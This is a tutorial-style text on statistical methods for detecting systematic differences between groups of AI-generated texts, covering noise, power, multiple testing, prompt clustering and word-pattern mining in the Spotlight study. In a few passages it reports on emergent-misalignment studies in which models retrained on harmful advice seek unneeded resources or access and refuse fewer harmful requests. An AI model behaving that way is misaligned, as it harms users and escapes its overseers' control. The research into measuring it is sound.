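# Comparing two groups of AI-generated texts to find systematic differences

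## What it means for two groups of generated texts to differ

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who build, study or buy them often want to know how two groups of generated texts differ. The texts may come from two competing models, from one model before and after an update, or from one model given two sets of instructions. Anyone who reads a few texts from each group will notice differences, because even a single model answers the same request differently each time. A comparison is therefore useful only if it separates differences that would recur in fresh texts from those that are due to chance in this batch.

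The *source* of a group of texts is whatever produced them. It includes the model, the prompt (the instructions and the request that the model receives), the settings under which the model runs, and any *persona*, meaning an identity that someone gives the model or expresses in the way a prompt is written. Settings alone can decide what a comparison finds. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take resources or access that its task did not need. Kaplan compared it with the same model retrained only on correct advice. When the harmfully trained model reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower, a gap within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points.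 The model's weights were the same in both runs, but the two runs count as different sources in a comparison.

### One source, many texts

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "No" has 0.4, about six in ten answers will open with "Yes", and the rest of each answer depends on which word was drawn. For each prompt, a source therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce. A *group* is a sample from that distribution. *Sampling noise* is the variation between texts, or between groups, caused only by the random draws.

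Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise, unless the low temperature is itself under study, because this alters the model's behaviour and can bias the result. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Two sources that open with "Yes" in 51% and 49% of answers are nearly the same, but at temperature zero one always opens with "Yes" and the other never does. Temperature zero also hides the large difference between sources at 60% and 95%, since both then open with "Yes" every time.

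Nobody can compare two distributions over whole texts directly, because a text of more than a few words almost never occurs twice. An analyst has to choose which properties to compare, and the choice isn't obvious. Participants in the research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) talked freely about the "diversity" or "similarity" of a model's outputs but had no shared way of measuring either. One of them wondered whether stories with many different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The answer depends on whether the analyst is comparing names or plots.

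### The size of a difference, and the prompts behind it

Take a property *h* that a text either has or lacks, such as "contains an apology". For a prompt *x*, write P(h | A, x) for the probability that a text from source A has the property. The difference between sources A and B is the average gap over the prompts:

D(h) = average over prompts x of [ P(h | A, x) − P(h | B, x) ]

For graded properties such as length or warmth, the mean score replaces the probability. The *prompt set* is the collection of prompts included in the average. A *systematic difference* is a nonzero D(h) over a stated prompt set.

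The formula gives a value only for a specified set of prompts. Suppose source A apologises in 80% of its replies to complaints and source B in 40%, while on trivia questions their rates are 0% and 10%. The difference is +40 percentage points on complaints alone and +15 on an even mix. With four trivia questions for every complaint it is zero, even though the sources differ on both kinds of prompt.

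Swings of this kind occur in published work on emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that in the original study, by Jan Betley and colleagues, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Nadaf therefore reports every rate together with the questions that produced it.

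Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this dependence on a larger scale. They retrained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, then tested them on both the eight standard questions and about 3,200 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. On the eight questions, the models retrained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero, but on the larger set, their discrimination had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Across the datasets, 21% of pairs ranked in opposite order on the two measures. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the first is a rate after training and the second is a change from the starting model, but both used the same scoring models and thresholds.

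The direction of a difference can also depend on prompt length. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed about 55,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two models' replies. The estimated ranking of five models changed as prompts grew longer, and for long prompts several of the models could no longer be reliably ranked against each other.

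### Detection, description and attribution

Someone comparing two groups of texts may want to know whether the distribution of texts changed at all (*detection*), how it changed (*description*), or what caused the change (*attribution*).

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A test on word frequencies may provide strong evidence that two groups come from different distributions, yet a reader may still not know what to expect from the next text. Even if we have checked carefully that the newer version of a model adds more warnings, we may not know whether the cause is new training data, a changed instruction or simply longer replies. A *confounder* is anything that changes along with the intended change and could explain the difference instead.

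Attribution therefore needs a control, which is another source that shares everything with the changed one except the suspected cause. In Kaplan's study, the original model refused 87% of harmful requests, and a version retrained on harmful medical advice refused 62%. A version retrained on correct advice refused 79%, so up to a third of the 25-point drop may come from retraining itself rather than from the harmful advice. With 35 requests in the test, the drop from 87% to 79% could also be due to chance. When the suspected cause is a persona expressed through wording, the matching control is a *paraphrase baseline*, the change that rewording alone produces while the persona stays the same.

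### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose 30 of 50 texts from source A contain an apology, and 25 of 50 from source B. The rates are 60% and 50%, and the observed gap is 10 points. The standard error of that gap, roughly the distance by which such an estimate typically misses the true value, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 points. The gap is no larger than its own typical error. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, which is compatible with no difference, with a large one, and with a modest one in the opposite direction.

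*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true rates really are 60% and 50%, a test at the conventional 5% level has a power of only about 17% with 50 texts per group. Five out of six researchers who ran this comparison would miss a real difference. For a power of 80%, the usual target, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385 texts.

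This is a simple case of a sample-size formula that Miller derives for language models. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many texts, here about 1,560 per group.

The noise also depends on how common the property is. Rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. Kaplan's set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models that did so between 63% and 85% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. A report of "no change" is of little use unless it also gives the smallest shift the test could detect.

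The *effect size* is how large a difference is, as opposed to how confident one can be that it exists. With 50,000 texts per group, a gap of one percentage point would be more than three standard errors from zero, but it might still be too small to matter.

The formulas above suit a yes-or-no property. A *permutation test* works for almost any measure of difference, from a gap in rates to a kernel statistic, which is built from similarity scores between pairs of texts. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that both groups come from the same distribution of texts. If they do, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and an analyst can shuffle them. The analyst computes the difference between the real groups, then reshuffles the labels many times and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

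It also helps to run the whole comparison on a case where the true difference is known to be zero. Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice and treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different sources. The typical gap was about 3 points. In 2 of the 40 cases the 95% interval excluded zero, the number expected at a 5% error rate. An analyst who had seen only one of those two cases would have wrongly reported that the model had changed.

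### Many candidate properties, many false findings

An open-ended comparison tests many properties of the texts, and each additional test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. If an analyst tests 1,000 properties that do not differ, each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to differ.

The share of findings that are false can be much higher than the 5% false positive rate of each test. If 40 of the 1,000 properties really differ and each test has 80% power, the analyst will find, on average, 32 of the real differences. The other 960 properties will add an average of 48 false ones. About 60% of the 80 findings will then be wrong, and the analyst can't tell from the list which ones.

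The usual remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises along the list. With 1,000 tests and a target rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0001 for the second, and 0.005 for the hundredth. The analyst finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and reports that property and all those before it.

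The procedure limits the expected proportion of false positives among the findings, not the chance of having any at all. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) corrects its own earlier version on this point. The guarantee fails if the analyst includes only the tests that looked promising. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, therefore applies the procedure across all comparisons, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

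This procedure sets a threshold of 0.00005 for the first of 1,000 properties, but a permutation test with 10,000 reshuffles cannot return a p-value below about 0.0001, as Nadaf notes. A lone real difference among the 1,000 properties, however large, would need at least 20,000 reshuffles to pass.

A separate problem arises when the analyst gets the idea for a property by reading the texts. If a reader notices that group A mentions the weather more often and then counts weather mentions in the same texts, the count will confirm the impression even if it arose by chance. A *candidate description*, meaning a proposed but unchecked statement of how the two groups differ, therefore has to be checked on *held-out texts*, which the analyst sets aside while proposing descriptions. This removes the advantage that a candidate has on the texts that suggested it. The correction is still necessary, since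 1,000 worthless candidates will yield about 50 false findings even on fresh texts.

Kaplan's study shows how large this advantage can be. A preliminary run over seven traits found the clearest shifts in two of them, one of which fell by about 18 points. Because Kaplan had used the data to choose those two, he or she wrote new questions for the main study. On the new questions, the fall was still clear but a third smaller, at 12 points. The preliminary estimate's uncertainty range included the later estimate, and some shrinkage is to be expected whenever a trait is chosen for its large effect.

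### Texts that share a prompt

The calculations so far assume that the texts are independent, but they usually are not, because researchers collect many texts per prompt. Nearly every text generated from a prompt about a delayed parcel may contain an apology, while none generated from a prompt about chess openings does. After the first ten texts about the parcel, further ones add little information about how often the source apologises in general.

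Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*. With *m* texts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between texts from the same prompt, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of texts by it gives the effective sample size. For 10 prompts with 50 texts each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 texts carry as much information as about 46 independent ones. Generating more texts from the same prompts would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50 however many are added. Generating one text from each of 500 unrelated prompts would give an effective sample size of 500.

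Keough scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, but the responses came from only 350 prompts, which recurred across eight model variants and three sets of instructions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, giving a design effect of 5.15, so the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. Keough reports that the paper's confidence intervals are therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow, although the main findings keep the same direction in a corrected analysis. Miller found a similar problem in common benchmarks, where standard errors that account for related questions can be over three times as large as those that ignore them.

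A prompt and its rewordings count as one prompt. Kaplan, for example, treats a question and its six paraphrases as a single unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a safety test needs before a result with no failures counts as evidence of safety, but the figures hold only if the trials are approximately independent.

Giving both sources the same prompts helps a great deal. If the parcel prompt draws apologies from everyone, it raises both rates equally and drops out of the difference. Two kinds of noise remain. One is sampling noise within each prompt. The other is the variation of the true gap from prompt to prompt, since source A may apologise far more than source B about parcels and no more about refunds. In Miller's notation, with *k* prompts and *m* texts per prompt from each source, the standard error of the difference is

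√( (ω² + σ²_A / m + σ²_B / m) / k ),

where ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances within a prompt.

With the same 10 prompts, 50 texts per prompt and correlation of 0.2, and with rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points if each source has its own ten prompts. It falls to about 4 points if both sources answer the same ten prompts and their true rates on those prompts have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who cares only about these ten prompts can drop ω², which gives a standard error of about 3 points. An analyst who ignores the prompts altogether would also get about 3 points, but would wrongly apply that figure to prompts in general.

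Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise over many pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, redrawing the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so averaging over repeated answers can remove much of the noise. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must be 11 points apart to count as different if their scores are compared only as totals. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

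Using the same prompts for both groups does not reduce errors in scoring. Most of this work scores texts with a *judge*, a language model that decides whether a description applies to a text. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little, because a model that misreads a text once tends to misread it again. In tests for *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by one model gave as much information as one to two independent ratings. Kaplan argues that a judge's fixed errors largely cancel when the same judge scores both groups, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. That is reasonable for a stable bias, but the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also introduce error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found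 that ordinary standard errors, which omit these sources of error, were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. Adding more texts makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around an estimate that would have been different with another judge.

### Distances that do not start at zero

An analyst may want a single number for how far apart two groups are, instead of testing properties one at a time. A common choice is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

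An estimate of this distance from a sample is almost never zero, even when the true distance is. Errors in an estimated gap in rates can go in either direction and average out over many repetitions, but a distance cannot be negative, so chance fluctuations push its estimate up. For example, suppose a source shows a yes-or-no trait in half its texts. If two groups of 20 texts are drawn from that source, the expected estimate of the distance between them is about 0.13. With ten equally likely categories instead of two, it is about 0.37. If each whole text is its own category and no text occurs twice, the estimate is 1, the largest possible value, even though both groups come from the same source.

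The same bias occurs in studies of political speech. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) counted two-word phrases to measure how differently Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress had spoken since 1873. There are so many of these phrases that a large number occur mostly in one party's speeches purely by chance. Standard estimates treat these accidents as partisanship, and the resulting bias can be many orders of magnitude larger than the true signal. Without correction, the parties' language appeared no further apart in recent years than in the past. The corrected estimates put the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech at 54% in the 1870s, 57% around 1990 and 73% by 2007–2009.

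Generated texts pose the same difficulty because there are many possible words and few texts. The remedy is to estimate how large the distance would be if nothing had changed, and compare the observed distance with that estimate. The estimate can come from reshuffling the labels or from taking a second sample from the same source. Domingues and colleagues re-measured single retrained models on different random draws of their questions and found that the largest gap in any one behaviour was typically 0.07. Between pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, the median largest gap was 0.28. The 0.28 should be compared with 0.07 rather than with zero, because redrawing the questions produces a gap even when the model is the same.

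### Proposing and verifying a description

The discussion above assumes that someone already has a property to test. Finding one is a separate task, and its modern form began with *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, in which Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out to generate a plain-language sentence that is more often true of one group of texts than of another. They scored each description by how well it would sort a random pair of texts, one from each group. A useless description scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If ties count as half, a yes-or-no property with rates of 60% and 50% scores 0.55, so a ten-point difference is hard to see in a single pair of texts.

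In the first stage of their system, OpenAI's GPT-3 read texts from each group and completed a sentence about how the second group compared with the first. Each prompt had room for only five texts per group, so the researchers ran GPT-3 on many different selections and collected 60 candidate descriptions. In the second stage, another model checked each candidate against 400 random pairs of texts. It judged which text in each pair fitted the description better, then judged again with the order swapped to cancel any preference for position. The system returned the five candidates with the highest scores.

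The researchers tried this on 54 existing datasets for which people had already written descriptions. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no special training and no verifier came close to the human description in 7% of cases. With training and verification the figure was 61%, and with the largest GPT-3 it was 76%. The system's description was sometimes more accurate than the human one. For example, several research groups had used a well-known dataset of supposedly subjective and objective sentences to test whether models can recognise subjectivity. The system correctly described one half as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries, which is where the dataset's creators had collected the sentences.

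These percentages and the models behind them are now out of date, but the scheme of proposing descriptions from a few texts and verifying them on many is still in use. Some of its limits had little to do with the models. A single short sentence may not capture a difference with several aspects, and readers from different backgrounds disagree about whether a word such as "offensive" applies to a text. The ranking also had no cut-off, so the system would have returned its five best descriptions even if both groups of texts had come from the same source.

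## Stories about doctors and farms: readers and programs look for a known difference

If a system returns five descriptions whatever texts it receives, its output does not show whether any of them is true. Researchers can test such a system by planting a known difference in the texts and checking whether the system finds it. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several programs and human readers this way. They then ran the most promising program on real prompts, where nobody knew the answer. Their method, Spotlight, describes a difference by listing words. Anyone can check such a list against the texts, but many differences do not depend on particular words.

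### Choosing words by compression

Each of Spotlight's lists is a *token pattern*, a set of words or punctuation marks that occur together in more texts from one group than from the other. A text contains the pattern {Dear, Professor} if both words appear anywhere in it, in any order. The program finds the patterns, and a person then reads some of the texts that contain them and works out how the groups differ.

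A few hundred stories contain thousands of different words and millions of possible pairs, so the program has to be selective. Spotlight uses the program Premise, which Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues built to find which inputs a model gets wrong (*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, 2021). For a system that answers questions about pictures, Premise returned the pair {how, many}, because the system was bad at counting. Spotlight has it compare two groups of generated texts instead of inputs a model got right and wrong.

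Premise selects patterns by compression. Imagine sending someone a list of the texts that contain the word "oatmeal". If *n* of *N* texts contain it, there are C(N, n) possible lists, the number of ways to choose *n* texts from *N*. Picking out the right one takes log₂ C(N, n) bits. For 60 texts out of 200, that is about 172 bits. If the recipient already knows which texts belong to group A and which to group B, the sender can list each group's texts separately, at a cost of

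log₂ C(N_A, n_A) + log₂ C(N_B, n_B) bits.

With 100 texts per group, the number of bits needed drops to 93 if all 60 texts are in group B, a saving of 79 bits. If each group has 30 of them, it drops to 169, a saving of only 3. Adding a pattern to the description also takes bits. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10, and the scheme adds several smaller amounts. The saving easily exceeds this total for a word that occurs in only one group, but not for an evenly spread word.

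Counting bits this way also keeps the list short. Once {breakfast, oatmeal} is on it, adding "oatmeal" alone saves almost nothing, because the recipient already knows where most occurrences of the word are. Premise starts with single words and joins them into longer patterns, at each step making the change that saves the most bits, until no change saves any. Every pattern must also pass Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide its occurrences at least this unevenly between the groups. Premise's designers required a p-value below 0.01 but did not correct for the many patterns tested, relying on the compression step to reject false ones.

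### Three planted differences

Hedderich and colleagues built each benchmark by generating many texts with a language model, splitting them into two groups, and editing the texts by rule. Because both groups came from the same source, any systematic difference between them resulted from the editing.

The simplest benchmark used stories about a male doctor. The researchers changed the pronouns in some of them so that 50% of the doctors in one group were men, compared with 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% in the other. With 100 stories per group, Premise missed the 60% case and found the rest. The significance test alone can explain the miss, because 50 men against 60 gives a p-value of about 0.10, ten times the threshold, while 50 against 70 gives about 0.003. The power calculation above showed that detecting a gap between 50% and 60% takes about 385 texts per group.

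Several rival methods did report a pronoun in the 60% case, including c-tf-idf, a formula that ranks words by how typical they are of one group. This is weak evidence that they detected the difference, because the benchmark gave credit to any method that listed a gendered pronoun and included no case in which both groups were half male. A method that always lists common pronouns would have passed every time. When the second group was 80% male, c-tf-idf succeeded with only ten stories per group, with eight men in the second group and five in the first. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

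In the second benchmark, the researchers planted whole phrases. They generated polite emails from a student to a professor and made half of them informal, for instance by replacing "Dear Professor" with "Hey". They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of reported patterns that are correct) with *recall* (the share of planted patterns found). Premise scored 0.37, and the three other methods that could process the emails scored 0. The first four words on c-tf-idf's list were "to", "you", "and" and "your".

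A score of 0.37 understates how useful the output was, because only exact matches counted. Premise returned {hope, email, finds, well} for the stock opening of a formal email and got no credit, because the pattern lacked "I" and "you". A softer score, which accepts any pattern that shares a word with a planted one, gave a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7. This score is too lenient, since a reader may learn very little from one shared word. The competing methods' scores of zero are also partly due to their design. For example, c-tf-idf can return only single words, and the researchers limited another method, PySubgroup, to four words per pattern because longer ones would have taken over ten hours per prompt.

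The third benchmark tested rare words. It used 10,000 favourable film reviews, with the approving adjectives and adverbs in half of them replaced by their opposites. Almost every method found the common replacements. Premise missed many of the less common ones, and only PySubgroup was reliable at medium frequencies. The edit affected over a thousand different words, most of which gave little evidence on their own. Together, the replacements made half of the reviews unfavourable, an obvious difference that no word pattern expresses directly.

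### Language models in place of the pattern miner

The researchers also asked language models to find the difference, giving the doctor stories to two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The stories averaged 443 tokens, so 50 per group came to about 44,000 tokens. At that size, the input to GPT-4o exceeded the API's limit on tokens per minute. The larger Llama ran out of memory at the next size, 100 stories per group.

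Those obstacles have largely gone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, accepts a million tokens at once. The largest comparison of doctor stories, with 200 per group, would take up less than a fifth of that. Only the film reviews, at about 1.9 million tokens, would still be too long.

A model can miss a difference between two groups of texts even when all the texts fit into its input. Hedderich and colleagues shortened each doctor story to its first two sentences so that the models could process more stories. GPT-4o found the pronoun difference with up to 100 stories per group but missed it with 150 and 200, although the larger groups contained more evidence.

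Newer models have had similar trouble. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long collections of short texts, each easy to classify, and asked questions such as which class was most common. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of one email comparison in the second benchmark. Scores rose by at most 11 points when the researchers supplied the class of every text, so the main difficulty was combining the information. At 256,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, and on 45% of them Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before answering. Stronger models have since appeared, but in October 2026 *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still described the benchmark as not saturated by frontier models.

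The order of the texts can also affect which differences a language model finds. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They asked a language model for surprising correlations, then reshuffled the texts and asked again. The model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature zero.

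These failures all come from asking one model to read all the texts and count the results itself. An analyst can avoid the counting problem by having the model classify each text separately, then adding up the results with ordinary software. The model needs a candidate description to classify by. More recent methods have a language model write the candidates and then check them on held-out texts, as in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026).

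### What people see in ten texts

Many people who compare prompts read a few outputs from each. To measure how well this works, Hedderich and colleagues recruited 50 people through an online platform and excluded three, one of whom had submitted a language model's answers. Each participant compared two pairs of text groups, with ten texts per group. The researchers had asked the model writing the texts for 30 words each, because people in a pilot study felt overwhelmed by longer ones.

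In one task, the texts described a doctor called Smith or Li, and the difference to find was the doctor's gender. In the other, the texts described a harvest. They all came from one prompt about a farmer in the United States, and the researchers then changed the crops in one group by hand, from corn to maize and beans. Each participant got a token pattern as a hint for one of the two tasks.

Without the hint, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the gender difference, and only 25% noticed the difference in crops. The crop figure may be low partly because corn and maize are the same plant. Someone who read "ripe corn" in one group and "golden maize" in the other could reasonably have seen no difference worth reporting.

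More strikingly, 54% of participants without the hint in the harvest task described differences that were not systematic, for example in hard work, machinery or farm size. They may still have read the texts correctly. Suppose 30% of the texts from a source mention machinery. If we draw two groups of ten texts from that source, the number of texts mentioning machinery will differ by three or more about 22% of the time. A reader could therefore correctly count machinery in five texts on the left and two on the right when the difference is due to chance.

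A harvest description has many such features, including sunshine, markets, baskets, community and hope. If ten of them each occur in 30% of texts, a careful reader will find, on average, two whose counts differ between the groups by at least three texts, even if both groups come from the same source. With 100 texts per group, chance would produce a gap of 30 percentage points in a given feature less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

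A better display of the texts does not remove this problem. In one study from *Beyond One Output*, 40 people compared 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts, either as a plain list or as a diagram that merged shared phrases into branching paths. They answered questions such as which prompt mentioned a given name more often, and their accuracy was 10 points higher with the list. In a separate task, judging which of two groups was more varied, people did better with the diagram. The correct answers to the comparison questions were based on the same outputs that the participants saw, so someone could have scored perfectly by reporting differences that would not appear in another 20 from each prompt.

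Significantly more of Spotlight's readers found each real difference when they had token patterns as a hint, and the average time spent on the harvest task fell from about five minutes to three and a half. The hint reduced false reports only from 54% to 43%. The researchers suggest that this reduction was small because nobody had told participants that the pattern covered every systematic difference.

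The hint also drew on more evidence than the readers had, because Premise had found the patterns in 100 texts per group and the readers saw ten. The study therefore compares reading ten texts with reading ten texts plus a summary of a larger sample. It doesn't show how people would respond to a wrong hint, since every pattern they saw was correct.

### A separator that changed the answers

In their first test on real prompts, Hedderich and colleagues varied the formatting, which should not affect the answers. Bangzhao Shu and colleagues had earlier found that language models answer opinion questions differently after trivial formatting changes, but had allowed only the answers "True" and "False". Hedderich and colleagues removed that restriction and asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, whether each of 500 statements was true. One version of the prompt separated its parts with line breaks, another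 with a double bar (||), and a third had extra spaces.

The model disagreed with 59% of the statements in the version with line breaks, 44% in the one with extra spaces and 92% in the one with the double bar. Premise detected this shift through the patterns {True} and {False}, and also found changes that a true-or-false format would have hidden. With extra spaces, 12% of the answers added a reservation containing the words "However" and "note", compared with 3% for line breaks and 1% for the double bar.

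The experiment used one small, old model, but it is not the only model with this sensitivity. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that adding up to two spaces at the start or end of a prompt produced very different documents. The size of the double-bar effect is a concern for anyone who compares personas or instructions, because a change in wording usually also makes small changes in form.

The counts behind these patterns also show why a person has to read the texts. The word "False" appeared in 447 answers with the double bar and in 89 with extra spaces, a gap of 72 percentage points. When the researchers determined what each answer said, the gap in disagreement was 49 points. With extra spaces, the model disagreed with 219 statements but often used other words, such as "I think the statement is" followed by its verdict. The 72-point gap therefore combined a real change of opinion with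 a change of phrasing.

### Doctor Smith and doctor Li

For the next comparison, the researchers asked Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3.1 for a short story about a day in the life of a doctor. They generated 500 stories with no name in the prompt, 500 about "the doctor Dr.Smith" and 500 about "the doctor Dr.Li". Premise reported {He, he} as more common in the Smith stories. The researchers then determined the doctor's gender in each story.

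| Prompt | Female doctors, Llama 2 | Female doctors, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, no name | 73% | 86% |
| Dr. Smith | 0.2% | 31% |
| Dr. Li | 44% | 79% |

With Llama 2, adding "Smith" turned a mostly female group of doctors into one with 499 men and one woman. Moving to Llama 3.1 made the doctors more often female under all three prompts, although "Smith" still had a large effect. (The text of the paper gives 56% as the female share for Li with Llama 2, but according to its table of counts that is the male share.)

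The counts do not quite support the conclusion that the model associates the name Smith with men. "Smith" also appears in 318 of the 500 Llama 2 stories whose prompt contained no name. At most 140 of those 500 stories could have had a male doctor, so at least 178 of the 318 had a female one. Unless "Smith" was often a patient, the model wrote many stories about a female Dr. Smith when the prompt gave no name.

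The prompts differ in more than the surname. One mentions "a doctor" and the other "the doctor Dr.Smith", with a title and a definite article. The Li prompt has the same form as the Smith prompt, so the Li stories serve as a partial control. The female share was 29 points lower with Li than with no name, and a further 44 points lower with Smith. Only the surname differs between the Li and Smith prompts, so the 44-point drop shows the surname's effect in prompts worded this way. Two surnames are too few to show whether Smith or Li is the unusual one.

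Upgrading another company's model shifted the stories in the same direction. In stories about Dr. Smith, the pattern {she, her} rose from 156 of 500 texts with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 451 with the newer GPT-4o mini. The upgrade also had effects unrelated to gender. In stories about Dr. Li, the share of texts mentioning oatmeal for breakfast rose from 0% to 61%, while the share containing the phrase "positive impact" fell from 78% to 0%. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, the name Juma went from 16 texts to 310. Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for oatmeal in advance, which is a good argument for searching the texts without deciding beforehand what to look for.

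### Personas, and patterns that repeat the prompt

The researchers then added personas to three of the opinion questions. They told Llama 2 that it was an agreeable, conservative or open person, described that persona in a sentence, and collected 500 answers for each combination of question and persona.

Some of the resulting patterns only repeat the instructions. On one question, the word "conservative" occurred in 489 answers from the conservative persona and in none from the agreeable one. {Smith} and {Li} are patterns of the same kind. They confirm that the model followed the prompt, which an analyst could have guessed without generating any texts. The pattern {established, norms} also repeats the prompt, though it could be mistaken for a finding about conservative arguments. It occurred in 130 answers from the conservative persona and none from the agreeable one, and the persona description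 contains the phrase "established social orders and norms".

An analyst can catch most of these echoes by checking whether a pattern's words appear in one prompt and not the other. An echo may still be worth reporting. In the separator experiment, 23% of the answers to the double-bar prompt contained bars copied from the prompt, which would matter to anyone whose software reads those answers.

The prompt makes some patterns likely without stating them, which puts them between a plain echo and a surprise. For example, the conservative persona wrote that gender roles had existed "for centuries". When the researchers changed the setting of a story about a doctor from New York to Houston, the name Maria went from 4 of 500 stories to 205. A larger share of Houston's population is Hispanic (44% against 28%), but the difference between the stories was far greater. Such a finding is informative mainly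 because of its size, so the analyst needs the counts as well as the pattern. Dr. Smith's gender is informative instead because the prompt gives no instruction about it.

Personas also changed the form of the answers. One true-or-false question was whether people who complain about discrimination are often just blaming others for their own problems. The conservative persona said this was partly true in about a fifth of its answers, while the agreeable persona did so in 2 of 500.

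On another question, 8% of the agreeable persona's answers contained the pattern {You, you, believe}. In these answers, the model stopped answering as the persona and told the reader what the reader believed. Someone who read ten random answers from the persona to this question would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing no example. The pattern miner could find this failure because it searched 500 answers.

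### Differences that words do not carry

A token pattern records whether certain words are present, but not their order, how often they recur or what they mean in context. It could therefore miss that one model puts its conclusion first and another puts it last, because their texts may contain the same words. Hedderich and colleagues plant differences in their benchmarks by replacing words, which gives word-based methods an advantage. They acknowledge that the benchmarks do not test for changes in topic, in the order of ideas or in how much information a text contains.

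Meaning that is spread over many words causes a related problem, as the film reviews showed. Premise can partly deal with this by treating words such as "color" and "colour" as alternatives within one pattern, but Spotlight switched this feature off for a fair comparison with other methods. Even with it on, a list of alternatives would cover synonyms better than something like sarcasm or condescension.

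Word patterns work best when the choice of word is itself the behaviour of interest, as it often is in computer code. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) compares sets of 22,000 programs from different models. The term "exist_ok" distinguished one pair of sets best. In Python, this option keeps a program from stopping with an error if a folder it is trying to create already exists. From this term, the researchers directly identified a difference in how the two models handle folders.

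To compare ordinary prose, Jiang and colleagues look for concepts instead of words. They pass each text through a separate language model and use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to re-express that model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognisable ideas, and the researchers count how many texts in each group activate each one. In a comparison of ten models, the method suggested that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the others, and a judge's labels showed a gap of 20 percentage points. A search for word patterns would probably have missed this difference, because a request for clarification can use many different words. However, a language model writes the label for each feature and can get it wrong, so the results are harder to check than a claim that a story contains the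 word "oatmeal".

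## Llama models behind commercial interfaces: testing whether two sources are the same

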